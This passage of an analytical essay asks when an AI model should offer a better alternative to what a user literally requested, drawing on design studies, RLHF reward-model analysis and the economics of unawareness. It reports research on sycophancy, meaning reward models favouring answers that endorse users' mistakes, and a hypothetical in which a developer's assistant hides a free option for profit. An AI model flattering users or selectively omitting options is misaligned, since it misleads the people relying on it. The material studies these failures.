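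The 48 participants were students or recent graduates. Twelve saw only the dials, twelve only the lists, twelve only the timelines, and twelve saw all three designs in varying order. They carried out four tasks on each design they saw, such as setting the heating for a holiday, while a member of the team played the computer and swapped the cards by hand. Then they answered twelve questions about each design on a ten-point scale, the last of which asked for an overall rating of its usability. The average scores on the other eleven were:

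| Design | Seen alone | Seen among three |
|---|---|---|
| Dials and clocks | 9.08 | 8.13 |
| Drop-down lists | 8.83 | 8.39 |
| Timelines and sliders | 7.92 | 6.89 |

All three designs scored lower when people saw them together, although the difference for the lists was not statistically significant. The dials scored highest when each group saw a single design, but the lists scored highest among people who saw all three. Tohidi and colleagues attributed this to participants' familiarity with drop-down lists from other software. The researchers thought the lists were arguably the least suitable of the three designs.

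The researchers also analysed the comments from half of the sessions. Each design received less than half as many positive comments when people saw it with the others, but this overstates the difference because those people were dividing their comments among three designs. In total, they made about seven positive comments each, compared with five or six from people who saw one design, and almost twelve negative comments each, compared with fewer than two. None of the 36 people who saw a single design rejected it outright, while three of the twelve who saw all three rejected one.

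Tohidi and colleagues had also expected people who saw three designs to suggest more improvements, but the number of substantial suggestions did not differ significantly for any design. The researchers conclude that this kind of test finds problems but not solutions, because users have no training in design and may not want to look naive in front of trained designers.

So if an assistant gives the administrator only a formula, her thanks are weak evidence that a formula was the best thing to give her. Asking her how to improve it probably won't help much either. The lower scores aren't necessarily more accurate, though. Tohidi and colleagues assume that people who have seen more designs judge better, but seeing other designs can also change people's preferences without making them better informed.

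### Making several things before choosing one

People who make designs also seem to benefit from having more than one. Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010), in *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*, asked 33 people, none of them professional designers, to make web advertisements for a student-run design magazine. Each person made five prototypes and then a final advertisement, with equal time and feedback. Seventeen worked in series, receiving written feedback after every prototype. The other sixteen worked in parallel. They made three prototypes before receiving any feedback, then two more, and received feedback on those before making the final version.

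The researchers ran all the final advertisements on the social network MySpace for 15 days. The parallel group's advertisements drew 445 clicks per million showings and the serial group's drew 398. MySpace tended to show popular advertisements more often, so the first five days give a cleaner comparison. In those days, each group's advertisements were shown just under 80,000 times, and the parallel group's drew 44 clicks while the serial group's drew 26. Seven judges, who did not know which method each participant had used, gave the parallel group's advertisements an average of 24.4 points out of 50 and the serial group's 21.7.

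Eight of the seventeen people in the serial group described the feedback as negative, and nobody in the parallel group did. Participants' confidence in their own ability rose by 2.5 points on a 20-point scale in the parallel group and by 0.4 in the serial group. Dow and colleagues suggest that people with a single idea take criticism of it personally.

They also think that immediate feedback led the serial group to keep refining one idea. Outside raters found the parallel group's prototypes more varied, with an average similarity of 2.78 on a seven-point scale, against 3.25 for the serial group's. But variety did not predict clicks or the judges' scores, so the benefit may have come from comparing feedback on several prototypes side by side. Clicks are a crude measure of quality. The advertisement with the fourth-highest click rate didn't mention the magazine, and the judges ranked it 32nd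 out of 33.

An administrator who tries a formula, reports a fault and asks for a better one is working in series. Her assistant could work in parallel by considering several ways to produce a clean list before settling on an answer. It wouldn't have to show her all of them, and a long list of options can itself do harm.

### Choosing an option that makes people speak up

A designer can show someone all of three prototypes, but when there are hundreds of options, someone has to pick a few to show. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) proposes a rule for picking them. The rule is for example-critiquing systems, which are search tools that show a person a few options and invite criticism. The tool adds each criticism to its record of what the person wants and searches again.

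Viappiani and colleagues give the example of a student looking for somewhere to live. She wants an unfurnished place within ten minutes of the university, but so far she has told the tool only that she wants a low rent. Direct questions could produce misleading answers. If the tool asks whether she would like a room, a studio or an apartment, she may say an apartment only because apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished. They call this a means objective, something a person asks for because they believe it goes with what they really want. The administrator's formula is also a means objective.

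Showing her the best match doesn't help much either. The cheapest option is a furnished room for 400 Swiss francs, 17 minutes away. If everything else on the screen is also a cheap furnished room, nothing prompts her to mention furniture. Viappiani and colleagues therefore propose a "look-ahead principle". The tool should suggest options that would have a good chance of becoming the best match if she stated one more preference, even though they aren't the best match now.

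One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every stated preference and better on at least one. While rent is her only stated preference, every cheaper place dominates every dearer one. A dominated option can escape if she adds a preference on which it beats all the options that dominate it, provided that it does no worse than any option it is tied with. The tool scores an option *o* by the chance of this happening:

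$$F(o)=1-\prod_{i}\bigl(1-P_i\,\delta_i(o)\bigr)$$

The product is taken over every feature *i* she has said nothing about. *P<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that she has an unstated preference about that feature, and *δ<sub>i</sub>(o)* is the chance that, given such a preference, no option would dominate *o* any longer.

One place on the list is an unfurnished studio five minutes from the university, for 600 francs. Two furnished rooms dominate it because they are cheaper, and they are 17 and 32 minutes away. The example sets *P* at 0.5 for every feature, and *δ* at 0.5 for furniture and 0.5 for the type of home. For distance, *δ* is 0.2. Her limit could fall anywhere in a range of 30 minutes, and the studio escapes only if it falls in the 12 minutes between 5 and 17. That chance of 0.4 is then halved, because the tool doesn't know whether she prefers to live near the university or far from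 it. The score is

$$F = 1-(1-0.25)(1-0.25)(1-0.10)\approx 0.49$$

The studio has the highest score on the list and is also the place she would choose if she had stated all her preferences. An older method, which suggests options with extreme features, might have shown her a furnished studio two minutes away for 700 francs. She could have concluded that living close to the university was beyond her budget.

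By the same rule, an assistant should not suggest a second formula to the administrator, because she probably has no unstated preference that would make it the best option. The export is a poor match for a request to tidy typed text, but it becomes the best option once she says she would rather not type, and hearing about it may prompt her to say so.

Viappiani and colleagues built the rule into a search tool for student housing. Some users saw the six best matches, and others saw the three best matches and three suggestions. Among 63 people who used the tool online, those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences during their search, compared with 0.64 for the others. Another 40 people, mostly undergraduates, used both versions under supervision and then read through all 100 apartments to decide which they liked best. In their first search, 72% of those with suggestions found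 that apartment, compared with 45% of those without. After the group without suggestions searched again with them, the share who had found their favourite rose to 80%, though practice could explain part of that increase.

People also chose more expensive apartments when they saw suggestions, with an average rent of about 570 francs, compared with 532 without them. Viappiani and colleagues took this as a sign of satisfaction, reasoning that people would pay more only for a place they liked better. But when low rent is the main preference a user has stated, most suggestions will be more expensive than the best matches. Seeing them may have changed what rent people thought was reasonable, much as an arbitrary starting number changed what students in a study by Ariely and colleagues would pay for a keyboard.

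The method suits unfamiliar choices that involve small or moderate sums, and Viappiani and colleagues recommend other techniques for very important decisions. The method also needs a complete catalogue of options, which the housing tool had. No one has catalogued the ways to produce the administrator's list, so her assistant has to think of the export before scoring it.

### How far an assistant resembles a designer

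Designers who use all these methods still fail often, though less often than many people believe. Goffin cites a survey in which 90% of new food and drink products in the United States had failed. *Success and failure rates of new food and non-food products* (Rutkowski, 2022) calls failure rates of 80 to 90% a myth and cites 19 peer-reviewed studies that found rates of 30% to 49%. *New Product Failure Rates*, an article in the *Journal of Product Innovation Management*, likewise puts the rate at 40% or less in studies since 1977. *How common is new product failure and when does it vary?* (Corsi et al., 2021) tracked 83,719 packaged goods launched in the United States between 2002 and 2009. Shoppers had stopped buying a quarter of them after one year and about 40% after two.

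Rutkowski thinks the myth persists partly because writers confuse launched products with ideas. One frequently cited article estimated that one commercial success takes about 3,000 raw ideas, but that half of all launched products succeed. Ideas that reach an online trial do better than raw ones, but most still fail. *Towards Continuous Compounding Effects and Agile Practices in Educational Experimentation* (2021) reports that 70% of promising ideas did not improve the measure they targeted, rising to 80 to 90% for products that companies had already tuned well. *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (2024) cites similar figures from several large technology companies.

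An assistant's suggestion is untested, like an idea for a new product, but it is seldom an invention. Exports already work in many offices, so the assistant only has to judge whether one would suit this administrator. Its suggestions could therefore fail much less often than new ideas do. A wrong guess also does little harm if the assistant writes the formula anyway, whereas a company can lose years of work on a failed product.

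The assistant, however, may have only a single sentence to go on, whereas a design team can watch dozens of people at their desks before it proposes anything. The team can also succeed despite being wrong about some of them. If most clinic staff are like Maya, who hates repetitive work, a booking system with a prominent export button will sell well even if Joan never presses it. But when an assistant is talking to Joan, its suggestion has to suit her, even if most other staff would want something else.

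Buyers can also refuse a product, as Ford's customers did when they went to General Motors. They can compare it with its rivals in the shop, and the company sees the result in its sales. The administrator can ignore a suggestion, but it reaches her in the middle of a task, from the source she already relies on for the formula, with no competing suggestion beside it. She may act on it within a minute. If she ignores it, the assistant can't tell whether the export was a bad idea or she was busy.

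That speed is also an advantage, because an assistant can ask the administrator where her list comes from and use her answer straight away, while a design team may need months to turn an observation into something she can try. Although each conversation has only one user, the company that develops the assistant has many. It could study them as a designer would, by sending someone to watch a few clinics on a Monday morning and going back a month later to see who was still typing.

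## How training on human ratings favours the literal answer

Collecting feedback for RLHF is much quicker than watching a clinic on a Monday morning, because a rater only has to read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. But the rater has usually never seen the clinic and won't be there to find out whether the answer helped.

### One comparison, from rater to assistant

Suppose the training data include the administrator's request, and the partly trained assistant writes two answers. One is just the formula. The other is the formula plus a note that many booking systems can export such a list. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer the formula alone, perhaps because it is shorter or because she didn't ask about exports.

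The reward model has to turn such choices into a score for each answer. Developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for things that people compare in pairs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, build their analysis on it:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

Here *x* is the request, *y* and *y'* are the two answers, and *r* is the score that the reward model gives an answer. *P* is the share of raters who prefer *y*. Turned round, the formula gives the gap between the two scores:

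$$r(x,y)-r(x,y')=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

When 60% of raters choose the bare formula, it scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the other answer. Only this difference is meaningful, since adding ten points to both scores would predict the same choices.

Suppose the raters could use both answers for a month before choosing, and 80% of them then preferred the one that mentioned the export. The gap would instead favour that answer by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Ordinary RLHF does not collect these later choices.

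Next, the developer adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from how it answered before. In the ideal case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the result is

$$\pi_{\beta}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where *π*<sub>base</sub> is the chance of each answer before this stage, *π*<sub>β</sub> is the chance afterwards, and *β* measures how hard the developer pushes for a high score. With only two possible answers, training multiplies the odds between them by *e* to the power of *β* times the gap. If the assistant mentioned the export in 20% of its answers beforehand, it would do so afterwards in:

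| Ratings used for training | Gentle push (*β* = 1) | Hard push (*β* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| First reading: 60% prefer the bare formula | 14% | 3% |
| Hindsight: 80% prefer the export line | 50% | over 99% |

So a modest majority of raters can almost eliminate the line about the export, even though 40 of the 100 liked it. Real training is messier because the reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, spread over many different requests, and has to estimate how people would judge answers that no one has rated.

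The gap also doesn't show why the raters split. All 100 might have found the two answers almost equally good, or 60 might have felt as strongly as Joan, who wants to read every name, and 40 as strongly as Maya, who hates retyping. The gap is 0.41 in both cases. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human judgements on each example and found that reward models matched people less well on answers that people disagreed about, even when the answers were of similar overall quality.

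### Options that no answer contained

If both answers had been bare formulas, the raters could only have shown which formula they preferred. Even a rater who thought of the export could not have voted for it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates the preferences that a comparison dataset can measure, which depend on how the paired answers differ, from the preferences that its raters express.

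Shapira and colleagues show that a reward model can learn to favour agreeing or disagreeing with the user only from comparisons between an answer that agrees and one that disagrees. The same reasoning applies to the export. If the assistant mentions it in one answer out of 100 and the developer pairs answers at random, only about 2% of pairs will contain one answer with the export and one without. If the assistant mentions it in 20 out of 100, about 32% of pairs will.

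A rare habit is also hard to strengthen once the reward model has learned to like it. For any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, Shapira and colleagues prove that ideal training changes its frequency by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Here *p* is the share of answers that showed the behaviour before training, and *m*<sub>1</sub>, *m*<sub>0</sub> and *Z* are the averages of *e*<sup>βr</sup> among those answers, among the rest and among all answers. If *p* is zero, training leaves it at zero, however much raters would have liked the behaviour. If the assistant mentioned the export in one of every 1,000 answers before training, a gentle push towards higher ratings would raise that to only about four in 1,000, even with the hindsight ratings.

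The formula treats each request separately, whereas a real model carries habits from one request to another. If raters reward an assistant for pointing out a simpler method in a coding task, it may start doing the same with spreadsheets. But raters can reward this habit only if some answers in the training data suggest a better route.

### Ratings that come too early

Raters typically judge one reply at a time, so they can check that a formula removes stray spaces but not whether the administrator is still typing a month later. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues argue in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* that judging replies this way trains assistants to answer at once. A question such as "Where does the list come from?" is useful only after the user has answered it, so a rater who sees the question alone may prefer a wordy or mistaken attempt at the task.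 Raters may also misjudge what the user wants.

Herlihy and colleagues used a language model to classify 600 requests sampled from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. More than 23% lacked something essential to a good answer. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, answered most of those directly. It hedged or asked questions more often as requests became vaguer, but direct answers remained by far the most common response.

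This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, and they call the link to human ratings a conjecture. They didn't compare GPT-4 with a version trained without RLHF, so the habit could have come from another part of its training. The evidence is also limited to questions, which make the user wait. A line about the export after a finished formula doesn't make the user wait, so raters have less reason to mark it down.

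Training on hindsight judgements, which users give after living with the results, would directly address the timing problem, but it wouldn't always favour the alternative. The 80% in the worked example depends on the export working in most clinics. If managers had switched it off in most of them, users might prefer the bare formula in hindsight too.

### Ratings that favour agreement

Raters seem to encourage sycophancy, the tendency of an assistant to go along with what a user believes even when the user is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues on comparison data from Anthropic, in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

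Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models pick up this bias. They took factual questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken suggestion, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

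The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it.

The reward model favoured the correction on most questions, and in those cases pushing harder for a high score helped. The problem is the large minority of questions where the reward model didn't favour the correction.

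The administrator hasn't said anything false, but her request implies that she has to retype the list, and Shapira and colleagues count implied beliefs as well as stated ones. A bare formula leaves that belief unchallenged, while the line about the export suggests it may be wrong. That line reads as a tip, though, and raters may welcome a tip even if they would resent a correction. The 30 to 40% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often reward models would penalise mentioning the export.

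Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request rates the answers, because someone with a misconception will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. If they are right, the administrator's own ratings would favour her assumptions more than a stranger's ratings would.

### Familiar text and similar answers

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the effect of this on ratings typicality bias, and propose that a reward model learns a mixture of usefulness and familiarity:

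$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

The first term is how useful the answer really is. The second is how likely a base model, one that has only learned to continue text, is to write it, and *α* is the weight raters give to that likelihood. The last term is noise.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates *α* from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then checked whether people rated the more typical answer as more helpful. They did, and the estimate of *α* was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. But equally correct answers can differ in usefulness. Typical wording may be clearer, in which case part of *α* reflects a real merit.

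Putting this reward into the earlier formula for the trained assistant gives

$$\pi_{\beta}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}, \qquad \gamma = 1+\alpha\beta$$

When *α* is positive, *γ* is above 1, so training exaggerates whatever the base model already tended to write. Suppose two answers are equally useful, and the base model would write the common one 80% of the time and the unusual one 20%, which is odds of four to one. If *γ* is 2, training squares the odds to sixteen to one, and the common answer appears 94% of the time. The usual response to a request for a formula is a formula, so an answer that asks about the booking system starts at a disadvantage even if raters find it just as useful.

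Jiang and colleagues measured how similar the answers of finished assistants are. They had 25 language models each answer 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or describing a phone case, 50 times per request. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and compared them on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82, and two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto word for word.

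Those figures probably exaggerate the sameness. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, they found that 20 to 32% still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but neither group collected human answers for comparison. But when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 604 of the 750 answers compared it to a river.

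Human ratings are probably one reason assistants favour the literal answer. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes research by Liu in which training on sample answers preserved variety, while a method that trains directly on comparisons reduced it. After the comparison training, between 40 and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, each drew answers that all had the same meaning. This is only partly a concern, since a factual question should often have one answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also reports that preference training reduces variety, but finds that training on sample answers can leave too little or too much variety, depending on the model and the data.

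The model can still produce the less common answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with their probabilities instead of one answer, creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, and the models recovered about two-thirds of the variety of a base model. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. But the administrator would have to think to ask for other approaches, and she believes she needs a formula.

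If answers are this similar, she may not learn much by trying a second assistant, which is likely to write another formula. Raters face the same difficulty, because when a model's answers resemble one another, raters will seldom see a pair in which only one mentions an export.

### The Fantasia diagnosis

Jo and colleagues describe what they call Fantasia interactions, in which several of these problems combine with users' haste and vagueness. The system commits to one reading of a prompt that "may only be an early, evolving signal of the user's intent". The name comes from the 1940 film in which Mickey Mouse, as a sorcerer's apprentice, enchants a broom to carry water and falls asleep while it floods the room.

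Jo and colleagues blame training that treats users' intentions as settled, users' own haste, and the product around the model. An empty text box encourages one-shot requests, and a monthly subscription makes each further prompt feel free, so people prompt quickly instead of thinking first.

They describe three failures that can follow:

- Premature execution happens when the system carries out a request before the user has worked out what they want. An applicant who asks for a personal statement too early, for example, gets a polished draft and then has to work out what is wrong with it.
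- False satisfaction happens when an answer feels helpful but leaves the user's longer-term goal unmet. Someone who is burnt out may welcome a list of productivity tips, feel better for a day and come back for more.
- Anchoring happens when the first answer becomes the reference point for everything that follows. The applicant may keep editing the draft's wording without considering a different story.

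False satisfaction describes the administrator better than premature execution does, because she already knows that she wants a clean list for less work. She thanks the assistant for the formula and goes on typing, and a rater who approves of the formula has no way to notice that she is still typing.

Most of this diagnosis is argument. Jo and colleagues draw together other researchers' measurements of parts of it, including vague prompts, impatience and sycophancy, but they don't measure how often any of the three failures occurs, or whether a different text box or payment plan would make them rarer. Their only test was qualitative. They tried CollabLLM and STaR-GATE, two methods that train models over several turns of conversation, on realistic scenarios. They used the results to illustrate that models trained this way mostly ask what the user meant or preferred, as if the user already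 knew. The examples don't show how common this weakness is.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Some researchers doubt that an assistant should aim to satisfy preferences at all, even with earlier and better-informed ratings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that raters usually answer a narrower question than what they want for themselves, such as how well a response follows the instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement.

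How to interpret the 60% depends on what the developer asked the raters. If the question was which answer followed the administrator's instructions better, the raters may have been right to choose the bare formula, since both answers contained it and the longer one added something she hadn't requested. The developer would then be wrong to treat a judgement about following instructions as a measure of what would help her.

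Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to relying on the user's own preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, while the usual methods assume that preferences stay fixed and don't depend on other people. Kanwal and Tran (2026) add in *Constructive Alignment* that people want things at several levels, from immediate urges to practical goals, identities and values, and often keep a goal while changing how they pursue it. The administrator could give up the formula and still want a clean list, but her rating of an answer wouldn't show whether it was about the formula or the goal.

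A partial fix is to aim for informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if they knew more. That works fairly well for the export, because someone can tell her about it and she can decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this approach fails when a person's values themselves change. Someone who takes up a new way of life may judge everything differently afterwards without being better informed, so the later preferences have no obvious priority over the earlier ones.

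Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should aim at the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit when it isn't sure what the user wants, and help the user make an informed choice without deciding for them. It would recognise that a person's values can matter more than an immediate request, and it would respect other people's interests. Developers would still use human judgements, but as evidence about whether an answer meets this standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF partly works this way already, whenever developers ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful.

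Their argument is philosophical, and they don't test it. The ideal gives a clear reason to tell the administrator about the export, but it doesn't settle how much to interrupt someone in a hurry. They leave the details for society to decide. They also accept that a single score can work for narrow tasks in which people readily trade one value against another, such as buying groceries. Saving time on an appointment list is close to that. The criticism applies more strongly when someone asks for career advice.

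Some of the earlier problems would also remain if raters were asked a better question. A rater who looks for good assistance still can't reward an export that neither answer mentions.

### When raters do reward a suggestion

The Bradley–Terry formula does not inherently favour the literal answer. If 60 of the 100 raters had liked the line about the export, the same gap of 0.41 would have favoured it. Many people who would never have thought of an export can see the point of one as soon as they read about it. Another known bias may also help. Herlihy and colleagues cite research suggesting that raters prefer longer, more detailed answers than users do, which would favour the answer with the extra line whether or not the line was any good.

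An excellent suggestion can also make up for many poor ones. Shapira and colleagues show that, when the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the reward's average preference depends on the mean of ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) over all the comparisons, which a lopsided vote affects heavily. Suppose that raters compare the bare formula with ten other answers, each of which adds a different suggestion. Nine of these lose by 60 to 40 and contribute −0.41 each, or −3.65 in total before rounding. The tenth mentions the export, wins by 98 to 2 and contributes +3.89. On average, the reward therefore slightly favours answers with a suggestion, although nine out of ten lost. It favours the export answer most, so training would push the assistant towards that one.

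It is harder to say whether training has had this effect on current assistants, because there are few direct measurements of how often they volunteer a better option. Schaeffer and colleagues came close to measuring this by accident when they asked models for a single metaphor about time and 132 of the 750 answers, or about 18%, offered several. Five of the 15 models produced most of those answers, so the behaviour varies a great deal even among recent models from three companies.

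The menus supplied most of the variety. A language model sorted the answers by what they compared time to and found 37 comparisons, 26 of which appeared only in menus. Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated that the answers as a whole had as much variety as 6.23 equally common comparisons would produce, while those that gave a single metaphor had only as much as 1.86 would. An assistant that offers more than the user asked for can therefore bring up ideas that it would hardly ever choose as its only answer.

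However, a second metaphor is still the kind of thing the user asked for. An assistant with the same habit could give the administrator three formulas and leave out the export.

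## Deciding whether an alternative is worth raising

An assistant that has thought of a better option still has to decide whether to bring it up. It can't leave that decision to the administrator, even though the suggestion would save or waste her time, because she can't judge whether the export is worth hearing about until she has heard about it.

### Why she cannot price the export

People can often work out what a piece of information is worth before they have it. Suppose the administrator wonders whether a formula could also sort her list, and a colleague could tell her in five minutes. If she thinks there is an even chance that the answer will save her half an hour, asking takes five minutes and saves 15 on average, so she should ask. But to work this out, she has to think of the possible answers and decide what she would do after each one. She can't include the possibility that the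 booking system can export the whole thing, because it hasn't occurred to her.

Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that such a command existed could still work out whether it was worth looking for, and might go looking. The administrator can't do this because the export hasn't occurred to her, so she has no probability to work with.

Economists have found unawareness hard to model. They usually describe what a person knows with a set of possible states of the world. She knows a fact if it holds in every state she considers possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) argued in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that such models leave no room for real unawareness. In one of their examples, a man has a house built without foreseeing that city regulations will forbid the driveway he wants. He doesn't know about the regulations, but it would be absurd to say he knows that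 he doesn't know about them.

They set three conditions for unawareness. A person who is unaware of something doesn't know that it is true, and doesn't know that she doesn't know. She can't know that she is unaware of that particular thing. And she is unaware of the possibility of being unaware of it. They proved that standard models can meet these conditions only in trivial cases, such as a person who is aware of everything. The cause is ordinary assumptions about knowledge, such as that people know every logical truth. Under that assumption, the administrator would know that her booking system either can or can't export the list, and she could hardly know that without having thought of exporting.

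Other theorists have since disputed how widely the result applies. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, built a more general model that does allow for unawareness. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) argues that the original proof does not establish its conclusion, and that standard models can represent two of three kinds of awareness. None of this helps the administrator with her calculation. She may suspect that she is missing something, which Dekel and colleagues find quite plausible, but she has no figures to multiply if she doesn't know what it is.

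Quiggin (2013), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, puts a value on awareness, but only from the viewpoint of someone who already has it. For example, a farmer might never have considered that a summer could be wet, although half of them are. He plants for drought and harvests 100 tonnes in dry years and nothing in wet ones, an average of 50. If he knew about wet summers, he could plant a mixture that yields 80 tonnes in any weather, so awareness is worth 30 tonnes a year to him. A perfect forecast would then let him harvest 100 tonnes every year, worth another 20. With a poorer mixture that yields 60 tonnes, awareness would be worth 10 and the forecast 40. Quiggin proves that the two values add up to the same total as long as the best possible harvest for each kind of weather stays the same.

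The farmer can't see any of this. He expects every forecast to predict a dry summer, so he wouldn't pay for one. He is unaware of a kind of weather and the administrator is unaware of an option, but both would undervalue help for the same reason. Galanis shows in *The value of information under unawareness* that information can even leave partly unaware people worse off, because they may misread it, which can't happen in the standard model.

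Once the administrator hears about the export, she still has to judge whether it would work for her. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) models this step. Suppose she has been comparing two options, tidying by hand and using a formula, and each will either finish before nine or not, which makes four possible states. The export is a third option that may or may not finish in time, so each state splits in two, making eight. Under the paper's axioms, she keeps her old odds, so if she thought the formula was twice as likely to finish in time as not, she still does.

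But the axioms don't determine how likely the export is to finish in time. Karni and Vierø reply that the usual theory doesn't supply a person's starting probabilities either. They also assume that discovering an option doesn't change how she ranks familiar outcomes. The experiments on constructed preference give some reason to doubt this. The administrator therefore needs the assistant both to suggest the export and to estimate roughly how likely it is to finish in time.

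### What an adviser may leave out

Someone who relies on an adviser to tell her what her options are is vulnerable if his goals differ from hers. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, analyse a client who approves a list of actions from which a better-informed expert later chooses. She can approve only the options she knows about, but the expert can tell her about others before she decides.

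Suppose a financial adviser always wants an investment 10 points riskier, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the one that would suit his client. She lets him choose because he will see market conditions that she won't. Those conditions are equally likely to call for any level of risk. In the simplest version of Auster and Pavoni's model, a client who knew every product would approve everything up to 80. The adviser does best by not telling her about the products between roughly 72 and 88. She then approves everything up to 72 and also the product at 88, because it is no further from 80 than the one at 72. He gets approval for a riskier product than she would otherwise have allowed, without telling her anything false.

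If she already knows the product at 80, this doesn't work, and he may as well tell her everything. If his taste for risk exceeds hers by 20 points, her limit falls to 60 and he hides the products from about 43 to 77. So the clients who most need to hear about moderate options have the advisers with the most reason to omit them. The trick also works only if the client has not thought of moderate products. If she knew they might exist, she could approve the whole range, including products she wasn't sure he could get.

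There is some evidence that this happens. Auster and Pavoni surveyed about 1,400 retail investors in Italy, and the less knowledgeable ones reported being offered fewer and more extreme products. These self-reports can't show that an adviser hid anything.

An assistant's developer might profit from its recommendations, even though the assistant earns no commission. For example, a company that sold the nightly copying program would profit if its assistant mentioned the formula and the program but left out the free export.

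### A rule for mentioning an option

Even an adviser with no bias can't mention everything. Assume that the assistant will write the formula whatever happens and is considering one extra sentence about the export. Let

- *p* be the chance that the export is better for this user
- *G* be what she gains if it is
- *L* be what she loses by following a false lead if it isn't
- *c* be the cost of reading the sentence.

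(In the first section *L* stood for the loss from not knowing about an option, which is closer to *G* here.) She gains *G* with probability *p*, loses *L* with probability 1 − *p*, and pays *c* either way. The sentence is worth adding when

$$pG-(1-p)L-c>0$$

which is the same as

$$p>\frac{L+c}{G+L}$$

Compare the administrator with someone who asks for a synonym for "important" in an email. The assistant could point out that the sentence might work better without the adjective. All the figures are invented:

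| | Export | Cutting the adjective |
|---|---|---|
| Chance it is better (*p*) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Gain if it is (*G*) | 90 hours | 2 minutes |
| Loss if it isn't (*L*) | 1 hour | 1 minute |
| Reading cost (*c*) | 1 minute | 15 seconds |
| Average result of mentioning it | gain of about 26 hours | loss of 21 seconds |
| Lowest *p* that justifies mentioning it | 1.1% | 42% |

The assistant should mention the export and give the other user a synonym without comment. It is equally sure of both suggestions, so only the stakes justify treating the users differently. Two hours every Monday add up to enough time that a suggestion would be worth a sentence even if it had only a one in 50 chance of being right.

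People also ignore suggestions. If *q* is the chance that she follows this one up, the average result becomes

$$q\,[\,pG-(1-p)L\,]-c$$

Even if *q* is only 0.1, mentioning the export saves her about 2.6 hours on average. Joan, who retypes her list to catch double bookings, would lose a minute reading the sentence and then ignore it.

### Why replacing the request needs more certainty

The assistant could instead run the export and not write a formula. Most of *G* then drops out of the comparison, because a user who would follow up a mention gets those 90 hours either way. Replacing the formula saves her only the trouble of running the export herself, perhaps five minutes. When the guess is wrong, she has to tidy the list by hand, which might cost her two hours more than an unhelpful mention would. Replacing beats mentioning only if

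$$p>\frac{120}{120+5}=0.96$$

For the same export, then, a 1.1% chance justifies a mention, but it takes a 96% chance to justify a replacement.

This depends on her following up the mention. If she would do so only one time in ten, a correct replacement gains her another 81 hours on average, and a replacement needs only about a 2% chance of being correct to be justified. The arithmetic would then favour overriding the people least likely to take advice. Part of the answer is that some people, like Joan, ignore the export because it doesn't suit them, so *p* is lower among those who ignore it. The rest depends on whose standard fixes *G*, which is a question about paternalism.

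### Acting, asking and waiting

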